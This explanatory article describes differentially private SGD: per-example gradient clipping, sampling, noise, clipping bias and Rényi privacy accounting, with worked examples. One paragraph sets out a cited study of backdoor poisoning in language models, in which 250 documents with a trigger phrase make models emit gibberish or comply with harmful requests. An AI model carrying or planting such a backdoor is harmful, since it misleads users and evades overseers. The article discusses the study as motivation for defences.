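# Gradient Clipping and Sampling from Differential Privacy as Limits on One Person's Influence over a Trained Model

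## What it means for one person's data to shape a model

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, trains machine-learning models while limiting how far any one training example can change the result. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the method for neural networks. At every training step, it draws examples at random, scales down any whose effect on the model exceeds a fixed limit, and adds random noise. It is meant to protect privacy by preventing anyone who inspects the finished model from telling with much confidence whether a particular example was in the training data. The same limit also matters to anyone worried about sabotaged training data or a model that mostly reflects its few most prolific contributors.

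### How training uses an example

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means searching for parameter values that make the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. A loss function measures how poorly they fit. For a language model, the loss on a sentence is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. The loss on a dataset is the average over its examples.

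The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times. Going through millions of examples for every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a batch, a small random group of examples. Each example in the batch has its own per-example gradient, which determines the direction and size of the step that would be taken if that example were used alone. The actual step is based on the average of these gradients.

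A single outlier can strongly affect the average gradient of a batch. Suppose that 99 of the 100 examples in a batch have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 50, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The large gradient adds 0.5 to the average. The other 99 together would add 0.99 if they all pointed the same way, but if they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add only about 0.1. In that case, the single example largely determines the direction of the step.

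A person's data continues to affect training after the step that uses it. That step slightly changes the parameters, which slightly changes the gradients computed from every later batch. Abadi and colleagues point out that there is in general no useful, tight description of how the final parameters depend on the training data, so they chose to control influence during training rather than afterwards.

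### Influence as a comparison of training runs

The influence of a record, or of a person, is the difference between the models that training produces with and without that data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the classical version like this, for an example z in a dataset D:

influence of z = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

Here θ(D) denotes the parameters produced by training on D, and m is the chosen measurement of the model, such as its loss on a particular test sentence. Influence therefore depends on what m measures. A recipe in the training data might have a large effect on how the model completes other recipes but no detectable effect on its arithmetic.

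The same data can produce different models, because training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. The formula ignores this randomness. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the same images of handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two images of the digit 1. Standard methods of estimating influence gave one of those images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later.

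We can learn very little about the influence of one person's data by training one model with it and one without it. Removing one example out of a million is a tiny change, and the difference between the two models may come entirely from randomness in training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest treating training as a draw from a distribution of possible models. The dataset determines the distribution, and each run produces one model from it. An example's influence is the change in that distribution when the example is removed.

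One remedy is to average the influence over many training runs, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls expected influence. This average is useful, but it can hide how much the effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Deleting the first raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every time, while deleting the second raises it by a full point in one run out of ten and does nothing in the others. Their average influence is identical, but the first should matter more to somebody who trains once, and the second to somebody who trains a hundred models and keeps the best. In a toy curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary widely between runs.

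Panda and colleagues define influence through a guessing problem. An experimenter flips a coin to decide whether to delete the data, trains the model, and has an observer guess the result of the flip from a chosen measurement. The experimenter repeats this many times. If the best possible guesser does no better than chance, the data had no influence on that measurement, and the easier the guessing, the greater the influence. Running this test directly takes hundreds of retrainings for each piece of data, which is infeasible for a large model, so Panda and colleagues developed a way to estimate the answer from a single run. The idea comes from differential privacy, which uses the same comparison between training with and without the data to state a guarantee.

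### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the definition in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. They considered a trusted server that holds a database of sensitive records and answers statistical questions about it. They required that changing any one row should hardly change the probability of any answer. They called this ε-indistinguishability, where the number ε (epsilon) sets how much the probability may change.

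Suppose each person's row holds a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, and the server publishes the number of yeses plus random noise whose average size is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published count is typically off by about 10. If one person's answer changes from no to yes, the true count might rise from 40 to 41, but the probability of any given published figure changes by a factor of at most e^0.1, or roughly 1.105. A reader can therefore learn roughly how many people said yes while learning almost nothing about that person.

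The amount of noise differential privacy requires depends on the sensitivity of the calculation, which is the most that one row can change the exact answer. For a count of yeses, the sensitivity is 1. If one row could change the total by 50, the noise would have to be fifty times as large. If there were no limit to how much one row could change the answer, no amount of noise would be enough. Ordinary training has no such limit because a per-example gradient has no maximum length, so DP-SGD has to impose one.

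Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added a second number, δ (delta), which made room for noise from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. DP-SGD uses that kind of noise, and Abadi and colleagues use the definition in this form. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

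Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For DP-SGD, M is the whole training run and the outcome is the trained model. D and D′ can swap places, so the inequality holds in both directions. If ε and δ were both zero, the two datasets would lead to exactly the same distribution of models, so no example would have any influence and the model would learn nothing from the data. Interpreting a particular value of ε in practice is harder.

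The δ is an allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and it has to be very small. An example that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues gave for another purpose shows why. In it, a procedure picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's row in full. Changing one person's row alters the result only if the procedure picks that person, which has probability 1/n. The procedure therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes someone every time it runs. Abadi and colleagues therefore recommend a δ below one divided by the size of the dataset.

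Neighbouring datasets differ by one unit of data, and the strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a unit. In the original paper, neighbours have the same number of rows and differ in the content of one. For Abadi and colleagues, one dataset contains a labelled image that the other lacks. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term *event-level privacy* when neighbours differ in a single event, such as one transaction. The unit could also be everything one user ever contributed, which gives a much stronger guarantee for the same ε.

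A privacy guarantee for single records is a weak guarantee for a person who wrote many of them. In *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 paper that gave the idea its present name, Dwork notes that when δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes a guarantee of c times ε for a group of c records. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by about 10%, but a hundred records from the same person can change it by a factor of up to e^10, about 22,000. That is the worst case, and the real effect may be far smaller.

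Even with the right unit, the definition limits only the difference that a person's own data makes. In Dwork's example, an adversary already knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the adversary then learns the average height of Lithuanian women from a database, they can work out Gross's height, whether or not her data was in it. No limit on influence could prevent this unless it made the database useless.

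The definition is also a worst-case statement, covering every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, including very strange ones. Panda and colleagues instead measure the influence of particular data in the dataset at hand. A record's actual influence can be well below the guaranteed limit, and it can differ greatly between records under the same guarantee.

### Why anyone would limit influence

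Most of this research is motivated by the fact that models memorise training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted open language models whose training data included the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt company's correspondence, and searched the output for email addresses and phone numbers from that archive. If an address occurs in only one training document and a model outputs it, that document clearly influenced the model, since a model trained without it would almost certainly never have produced the address. Rare text can be extracted as well as common text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts earlier attacks that recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive, just by querying a model. Still, Makhlouf and colleagues found that extraction became easier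 as models grew and as an item occurred more often in the training data. The second finding means that the unit of protection matters, because limiting each document's influence does much less to protect an address that appears in two hundred documents.

Some people also add data to do damage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough for models of every size to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text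 as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

In this attack, a contributor's influence did not shrink in proportion as the dataset grew, though most people would have guessed that it would. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is fairly harmless, but the team saw the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. A limit on influence is a natural defence to try, but one attacker can write all 250 documents, so here too it matters whether the limit applies to each document or each person.

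People can also have a large influence on a model without meaning any harm, simply by contributing a lot of data. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied over 570,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and classified 34% of them as requests for fiction. Two percent of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and some asked for variations on one story for months. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%. (The data are anonymous, so they used scrambled internet addresses and similar prompts to estimate which conversations came from the same person.) If a developer trained on the raw logs, the model's training data on what people want from a chatbot would come largely from a small number of enthusiasts. This pattern is common.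 *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings in Community Notes, the system on the platform X in which users rate one another's corrections to posts.

These figures show who supplied the data, not how much each person influenced the model. A model probably learns less from the fortieth version of a story than from the first. But heavy contributors raise a question that the other two problems do not, because the complaint here is about how much one person contributes relative to others.

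### Capping and balancing

Suppose two people at a residents' meeting usually talk for twenty minutes each, while a shy neighbour talks for thirty seconds. If the chair caps everyone at five minutes, the two talkers lose three quarters of their time and the neighbour still speaks for thirty seconds. The meeting becomes more equal, with the ratio between the longest and shortest speaking times falling from forty to ten, but only as a side effect of the cap. To balance the meeting, the chair would have to give everyone the same few minutes or encourage the quiet people to say more.

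Equal amounts of text, or gradients of equal length, may not change a model equally, which makes it hard to balance people's influence over it. A meeting has the same problem. If the chair cut the speaking limit to thirty seconds, everyone who wanted to talk would get equal time, but most of what they had to say would go unsaid. Their effects on the decision could still be unequal, since a new point can matter more than the sixth repetition of a popular one.

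Differential privacy sets a maximum on one person's influence over a trained model, but no minimum. A training method can therefore satisfy the definition while one person's influence is at the limit and another's is close to zero. DP-SGD, which was built to meet this definition, scales down gradients that exceed a set length and leaves shorter ones unchanged. Abadi and colleagues scale gradients down because their privacy proof requires "bounding the influence of each individual example".

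## How DP-SGD clips, samples and adds noise

Researchers had trained models with noisy gradients before Abadi and colleagues did. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate published *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Differentially Private Updates* in 2013, and Bassily, Smith and Thakurta published *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* in 2014. Such theoretical work typically assumed that no example's gradient could exceed a known length. Chen, Wu and Hong point out in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) that this length is usually unknown for a neural network, and that computing it would require finding the worst case over all possible examples and parameter values. Abadi and colleagues instead made the limit part of the algorithm.

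### One training step

Before training starts, the developer chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η, which sets how far the parameters move, and an expected batch size L. If the dataset has N examples, the sampling rate is q = L/N. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Put each of the N examples into the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch.
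3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by L, multiply by η, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Clipping leaves a gradient unchanged if its length is C or less. If the gradient is three times as long as C, clipping divides it by three, which reduces its length to C without changing its direction.

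Abadi and colleagues trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with an L of 600, so q was 0.01 and each image entered one step in a hundred on average. Their proof assumes independent draws, but they shuffled the images and cut them into batches, and this mismatch affects the guarantee. With independent draws the batch size varies, but the algorithm always divides by L. If it divided by the number of examples it drew, adding one example would also slightly reduce the weight of all the others.

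### A batch of four

Take a model with only two parameters, a clipping norm of 1 and a batch of four examples.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |
| Sum | (2.7, 3.4) | 4.3 | (0.3, 0.2) |

Clipping changes only example 2's gradient, which changes the sum from (2.7, 3.4) to (0.3, 0.2). The unclipped sum points within two degrees of example 2's gradient, so the other three examples barely affect its direction. Without example 2, the sum would be (−0.3, −0.6). Including example 2 therefore moves the unclipped sum by a distance of 5 and the clipped sum by 1.

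Even after clipping, example 2 reverses the direction of this step because the other three gradients partly cancel. The clipping norm limits how far one example can move the sum, but one example can still reverse the sum's direction when the other gradients add up to little.

DP-SGD then adds noise with σ = 1. Each entry of the sum receives a random number whose typical size is 1, which is larger than the entries themselves. If the draws are −0.8 and 1.1, the noisy sum is (−0.5, 1.3), and dividing by 4 gives (−0.125, 0.325). With 400 examples in the same proportions, the clipped sum would be (30, 20) but the noise would still have a typical size of 1, which is why private training works better with large batches.

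Developers also clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, trace the practice to a 2012 remedy for gradients that grew out of control in recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. Abadi and colleagues note that clipping the batch average is usually enough for that purpose. Here the average is (0.675, 0.85), with a length of about 1.09, and clipping it to length 1 gives roughly (0.62, 0.78). Clipping the average doesn't change its direction, so example 2 still dominates.

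Removing example 2 would move this clipped average by about 1.17. When DP-SGD clips each example separately, the same removal moves the average by 0.25, which is C/L. The gap grows with batch size. In a batch of 10,000, per-example clipping at C = 1 limits each example's effect on the average to 0.0001, while one large enough gradient could still move a clipped average from one extreme to the other, a distance of 2.

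### What each part limits

Clipping limits the size of a push. At any one step, an example can directly move the parameters by at most ηC/L.

Sampling limits how often training uses each example. At q = 0.01, a run of 10,000 steps uses each one about 100 times. Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023), in *Have it your way*, give the intuition that the more often training uses a data point, the more information about it can leak. Because the draws are random, an outsider also doesn't know which steps used a given example.

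Noise limits how well anyone can detect one example's effect on the sum. Suppose an observer sees the noisy sum and knows everything about the batch except whether it contained a particular example. The observer has to decide which of two bell curves the sum came from. Their centres are at most C, the clipping threshold, apart, and each has a standard deviation of σC, so they are separated by at most 1/σ standard deviations. At σ = 4, a value that Abadi and colleagues used, the best possible guesser would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. This figure applies to a single step, and a privacy accounting method is needed to calculate the combined effect of thousands of steps.

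For a fixed noise multiplier σ, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the clipping norm C. Halving C halves both the most that one example can contribute to the summed gradient and the standard deviation of the noise, so their ratio stays the same. The choice of C does affect how well the model learns.

Noise also doesn't reduce an example's average effect. The noisy sum still contains the whole clipped gradient, so averaging many repeats of the same step would cancel out the noise and leave the gradient. If the goal is to limit one person's influence on the model rather than to protect privacy, most of the direct reduction comes from clipping and sampling.

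### Why clipping alone is not enough

If the developer clips the gradients but adds no noise, every step still stays within the limit of C/L. But an observer who knows the other three examples can tell whether example 2 was in the batch, because the sum is (0.3, 0.2) with it and (−0.3, −0.6) without it. If S in the definition of differential privacy contains only the outcome (0.3, 0.2), its probability is 1 with example 2 and 0 without it. Multiplying 0 by e^ε still gives 0, so δ would have to be 1, which guarantees no privacy.

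Random sampling does not make training private without noise. If each step includes an example with probability q = 0.01, the chance that the example is left out of all 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If including the example in any batch always leads to parameters that training without it could not produce, δ must be at least 0.99996.

Clipping without noise also guarantees little about how far apart two finished models can be. Once two training runs differ at one step, their later gradients differ too. Clipping limits the length of those gradients but not their direction, so the runs can keep drifting apart. Over T steps with batches of size L, each run can move up to ηCT, so clipping alone guarantees only that the final models are within 2ηCT of each other. Abadi and colleagues warn that adding enough noise to the finished model to hide this worst-case gap would destroy the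 model's usefulness.

Adding noise at every step avoids this problem. The privacy proof assumes that the observer sees every intermediate model. From any of those models, the clipped sums with and without the example differ by at most C, and the noise masks a difference of that size. The example's indirect effects on later steps need no separate bound, because they reach those steps only through models the observer has already seen.

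The noise also has to come after the clipping. Chen and colleagues studied a variant that adds extra noise to each gradient before clipping it, and note that this noise gives no privacy guarantee by itself. For example, if a gradient has length 5,000 and the noise has length 1, their sum points in almost the same direction as the gradient, so clipping returns nearly the same vector every time.

### Clipping bias

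In the batch of four, clipping shortened the sum and turned it by about 18 degrees. That turn is an error for anyone trying to minimise the average loss, and if it remains after averaging over all possible batches, it is called clipping bias. Moradi Kalarde, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Sigmoid Clipping for Balancing the Direction–Magnitude Mismatch Trade-off*, attribute the change of direction to unequal scaling. Here, clipping divided the gradient of example 2 by five and left the others alone. Dividing all four gradients by five would keep the original direction, giving (0.54, 0.68), but example 2 would dominate the sum as much as before. Some of what optimisation researchers call bias is therefore an intended effect of limiting influence.

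The bias can still lead training to a poor solution. Chen and colleagues give an example with one parameter, x, and three data points, −3, −3 and 9. The loss is half the squared distance from x to each point, averaged over the points, so the best x is their mean, 1. At x = 1 the gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, whose average is 1/3, so training moves x away from the mean. Working the example through shows that x settles at −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. This is much closer to the median, −3, than to the mean, because clipping limits the outlier's influence.

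In the other example, the points are −3 and 3. The best x is 0, but for every x between −2 and 2 the clipped gradients are 1 and −1, so they cancel and don't move x toward 0.

Private training often works well despite this, even with a small C, and Chen and colleagues offer an explanation. They proved that if the per-example gradients are spread symmetrically around the true gradient, the clipped average still points in a useful direction. They then projected gradients from training on two real datasets onto random planes and found that the distributions started out lopsided but soon became roughly symmetric. This is encouraging, but it covers only two datasets, and a person whose data is unlike everyone else's is the kind of case that breaks the symmetry.

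Without symmetry, Koloskova and colleagues proved that some bias is unavoidable. Let s be the standard deviation of the per-example gradients around their average. At an optimum, the true gradient has length zero. Clipped training can get stuck where its length is, up to a constant factor,

min(s, s²/C)

If s is 10, the worst-case figure stays at 10 when C rises from 1 to 10, and falls to 1 when C reaches 100. Smaller steps and larger batches don't remove the bias, because DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging. Clipping only the gradient of the whole dataset would preserve its direction and just slow training.

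A developer could try to avoid the bias by raising C as training gets longer. Earlier proofs that clipped training reaches the exact optimum relied on this when gradients are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long ones occur too often for the usual statistics to apply. DP-SGD cannot easily do the same, because its noise grows in proportion to C. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) analyses heavy-tailed gradients with a fixed C and proves that training then reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, but gets there faster. Ignoring the privacy noise, the part of the error that depends on the number of steps K shrinks roughly as 1/√K. For moderately heavy tails (α = 1.5 in the paper), the earlier rate was 1/K^(1/3), so cutting that part of the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many steps instead of 1,000.

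Khah and colleagues also show that the size of the neighbourhood depends on clipping bias, which generally shrinks as C grows, and on privacy noise, which grows with C and with the strictness of the privacy guarantee. The developer can reduce one by accepting more of the other, but cannot eliminate both.

### Choosing the clipping norm

Abadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off and suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. They used a C of 4 for each layer of the network when training on handwritten digits, and 3 when training on small colour photographs. Measuring the median and comparing several values of C both use the private data, so each adds to the privacy loss.

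In *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained image models on 87,000 photographs of scenes and found that the best clipping bound C was larger under strict privacy than under loose privacy. Existing theory had suggested the opposite, because stricter privacy calls for a larger σ, which makes each unit of C add more noise. They also report that many papers fix C at 0.1 or 1 for every experiment.

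To find out why, they derived the C that brings the noisy, clipped sum as close as possible to the unclipped sum, measured by mean squared error. When just one gradient g in the batch is longer than C, their formula reduces to

C = ‖g‖ / (1 + σ²d)

where d is the number of parameters being trained. In the batch of four, with σ = 1 and d = 2, the best C is 5/3, or about 1.67. If example 2's gradient were twice as long, the best C would also double. So more noise pushes C down, and longer gradients push it up. In real training the two are connected. Noise makes learning harder, examples that the model would otherwise have mastered stay difficult, and their gradients stay long. Rehn and colleagues measured the gradients after training and found that they were indeed much longer under strict privacy. A less capable pretrained model had a similar effect on the best C.

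This explains their results well, but the formula measures error against the unclipped sum, so any reduction in example 2's influence counts as an error. Someone who wanted to limit that influence for its own sake would choose a smaller C than the formula gives and accept some loss of accuracy. A small C also most affects the examples and classes that are hard for a model to learn, which can hurt minorities.

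### Adaptive and normalised clipping

Since gradients change during training, several methods let C change too. A common one tracks a quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median, by raising C when DP-SGD clips more than half the batch and lowering it when DP-SGD clips less than half. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, proved that this method is biased much as a fixed C is, though a careful schedule for the quantile and the step size can reduce the bias. C can also shrink to a tiny value when most examples are easy and have small gradients. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, propose a lower bound on C to prevent this.

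Quantile methods usually need an additional private measurement of the gradient lengths. *SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets this information without any additional privacy loss. A gradient shorter than C has room for extra entries before its length reaches C. In the batch of four, example 1 has length 0.5, so extra entries with a combined length of up to √(1 − 0.5²), about 0.87, would keep the extended gradient's length within 1. SlaClip fills a few such entries according to how much room each gradient leaves, and fills them with zeros if the gradient reaches C. It then sums the extended gradients and adds the usual noise to every entry of the sum.

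The extra entries of the noisy sum show roughly how many gradients have norms close to C and how many have norms close to zero, and SlaClip uses both to adjust C for later steps. No example can move the extended sum by more than C, so the privacy guarantee is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD. Zou and colleagues report that SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy among the private methods in every setting they tested, and that it was less sensitive to the starting value of C. SlaClip makes C easier to choose, but it clips gradients in the same way, so the bias results still apply.

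Other recent work changes the shape of the limit. Ordinary clipping treats all directions alike, although gradients tend to be larger in some directions than in others. *GeoClip* (2025) clips gradients in a coordinate system fitted to earlier noisy gradients, and in its tests converges faster than previous adaptive methods. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) also transforms each gradient before clipping it, and proves that the choice of transformation affects the size of the clipping bias.

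A simpler option is to give up on C and make all gradients about the same length. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a smooth version, which replaces each gradient g by

g / (α + ‖g‖)

where α is a small positive number. The result is always shorter than 1, so the privacy proof works as it does for clipping. A popular variant called automatic clipping uses the same formula, and *From Gradient Clipping to Structural Refinement* (2026), which applies it to medical images, sets the constant to 0.01. With that value, example 1's gradient grows from length 0.5 to 0.98, example 2's shrinks from 5 to just under 1, and the sum of all four becomes about (0.20, 0.59).

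Unlike clipping, normalisation raises small contributions as well as limiting large ones. At each step, it gives every example in the batch a contribution of nearly equal length, though their effects may still differ. An example the model already handles well can therefore make about as large a contribution as one it gets badly wrong.

Rehn and colleagues compared automatic clipping with the best fixed C they found. On the scene photographs, with a strict ε of 0.5, automatic clipping reached 40.3% accuracy and the tuned C reached 43.0%. At ε = 8, the accuracies were 65.0% and 66.0%. On CIFAR-100, an easier image dataset with classes of equal size, the gap was half a percentage point at ε = 0.5 and a tenth of a point at ε = 8.

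## What the proofs guarantee

Clipping and normalisation both ensure that one example can change the sum of gradients by no more than a known length. The privacy proof assumes nothing else about the data, so it holds regardless of what the examples contain, how hard they are to learn, or whether the finished model performs well.

### Building the guarantee

Clipping gives the sum a sensitivity of C when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed example. If they differ by one swapped example, the sensitivity is 2C, because the old gradient and its replacement can point in opposite directions. The same training run therefore generally has a larger ε under the swap definition. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for adding or removing an example also satisfies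 (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-differential privacy for swapping one. The worked figures below are for adding or removing one example.

Gaussian noise then makes a single step private. The privacy loss of a noisy sum is the natural logarithm of how probable that sum was with the example divided by how probable it was without it. At a loss of 0, the two probabilities are equal, so an observer who sees the sum learns nothing about whether the example was included. At a loss of 1, the sum was e times (about 2.7 times) as probable with the example. Steinke shows that under Gaussian noise the privacy loss follows a bell curve. If the example's gradient has the full length C, the curve has mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, which are about 0.03 and 0.25 at σ = 4.

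Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite ε covers every possible outcome, and the proof needs δ to allow for the far tail. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that one Gaussian release satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so there is no single correct pair. At σ = 4, for a step that uses the entire dataset, one pair on this curve is ε = 1.3 and δ = 10^-8.

Random sampling strengthens the guarantee. If an example enters a step with probability q = 0.01, then 99 times in 100 the step runs exactly as if the example didn't exist. In the remaining case, an outcome can be up to e^ε times as probable. Averaging the two cases gives a factor of at most 1 − q + q·e^ε, so the new ε is

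ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

and δ shrinks to qδ. This takes the step above from ε = 1.3 to about 0.026, and from δ = 10^-8 to 10^-10. Researchers call the effect amplification by sampling. It depends on the observer not knowing who is in the batch. It also needs draws that are close to independent. Steinke notes that there is no meaningful gain if a procedure uses everybody with probability q and nobody otherwise. In that case, any trace of one person's data would reveal that the procedure had used everyone else's too. (Shuffled batches don't meet this condition either.)

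Training releases thousands of noisy sums, which together can reveal private information even if each is harmless alone. Steinke gives the example of an employer who regularly receives a count of the staff using prenatal care. One count reveals nothing about any particular employee, but if the count rises on the day somebody joins the company, the new employee is probably using it. Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss from many releases. They hold even when each release depends on earlier ones, as in training, where every gradient depends on the current parameters.

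Once a model has been trained with differential privacy, nothing anyone does with it can weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. An attacker can query the model a million times or inspect every parameter, and a developer can compress it or fine-tune it on public text. All of this counts as post-processing. If two distributions of models are hard to tell apart, applying the same calculation to both can't make them easier to tell apart. An attacker's background knowledge doesn't weaken the guarantee either. Abadi and colleagues allow for an adversary who controls all the training data except the one record under attack.

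### Adding up 10,000 steps

The simplest composition theorem adds up the steps' ε values and, separately, their δ values. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 steps and a target δ of 10^-6, each step has an ε of 0.026, so the total ε is about 260. Since e^260 has more than a hundred digits, a guarantee with that ε is worthless.

The simple sum uses the worst-case loss at every step. Steinke uses a series of k noisy counts to explain why this worst case almost never happens. The total loss reaches its maximum only if all k random draws fall on the same side of zero, which has probability 2^−k. Usually some steps make the example's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, so the losses partly cancel. The typical total therefore grows roughly with the square root of T instead of with T. If we allow a small δ, the guarantee doesn't have to cover the rare runs in which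 nearly every draw goes the same way.

An accountant is a method for computing the total ε and δ of a run. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant along with DP-SGD. For the same q, σ and T but a δ of 10^-5, it gave an ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from strong composition, the best general-purpose theorem available at the time.

The moments accountant survives today as Rényi accounting. Let Z be the privacy loss of a random outcome. For any number α above 1, called the order, the Rényi cost of a step is

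1/(α − 1) · ln E[e^((α − 1)Z)]

where E denotes the average over outcomes. (The calculation covers both directions, from training with the example to training without it and back, and keeps the larger cost.) A larger α gives more weight to rare outcomes with a large loss. The advantage of this measure is that the costs of successive steps at the same order simply add up.

Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, proved that one DP-SGD step costs at most 2q²α/σ². The cost of the whole run is therefore at most

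2Tq²α/σ²

The square on q means that halving the sampling rate cuts the bound to a quarter. The theorem has conditions: Poisson sampling, q of at most 1/5, σ of at least 4, and an α that is not too large. With L = ln(1 + 1/(q(α − 1))), the two limits on α are

α ≤ ½σ²L − 2 ln σ

α ≤ (½σ²L² − ln 5 − 2 ln σ) / (L + ln(qα) + 1/(2σ²))

A developer who trains with σ = 1 can't use this formula at all and has to compute the cost numerically.

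The last task is to turn the total Rényi cost, R, into an ε and a δ. The probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε is at most e^(−(α − 1)(ε − R)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the simple conversion:

ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

In the example, R = 2 × 10,000 × 0.0001 × α/16 = α/8, and ln(1/δ) is 13.8. Raising α makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Their sum is lowest near α = 11.5, where it is 1.44 + 1.31, or about 2.75. At α = 11.5, the first condition allows orders up to about 16 and the second allows far more, so the result is valid.

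It is also much larger than it needs to be. For whole-number orders, Mironov and colleagues give the exact cost of a step as ln(A)/(α − 1), where A is the sum over k from 0 to α of

(α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α − k) · q^k · e^((k² − k)/(2σ²))

At α = 12, this gives a total cost of 0.39 for the run, compared with 1.5 from the closed formula. The conversion can improve too. Boenisch and colleagues use a tighter one:

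ε = R + ln((α − 1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1)

Here is what each method gives for the example, with the best α in each case:

| Method | ε at δ = 10^-6 |
|---|---|
| Adding up every step's ε | about 260 |
| Closed Rényi formula, simple conversion | 2.75 |
| Closed Rényi formula, tighter conversion | 2.42 |
| Exact Rényi cost, simple conversion | 1.38 |
| Exact Rényi cost, tighter conversion | 1.17 |
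| Lossless accountant (estimate) | 1.08 |

The training run is the same in every row, and only the proof improves. Two published values of ε are therefore hard to compare unless both papers name the privacy accountant they used.

The last row comes from a newer kind of accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss and combines the distributions from all the steps numerically. A Rényi accountant keeps only one summary figure for each order, so it loses some information. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proves which conversion from Rényi costs is the best possible. A stronger guarantee than this conversion gives requires more information about the training method than its Rényi costs.

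Lossless accountants don't always give the smallest ε. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) studies batches of a fixed size, with neighbouring datasets that differ by a swap of one record for another. Any accountant needs a pair of worst-case distributions to represent training on the two datasets. A lossless accountant needs a pair that is the worst case in every respect, while a Rényi accountant can use a milder pair that is the worst case at one order. The paper uses such pairs to derive a new Rényi bound, which gives a smaller ε than the lossless accountants at many settings but not all.

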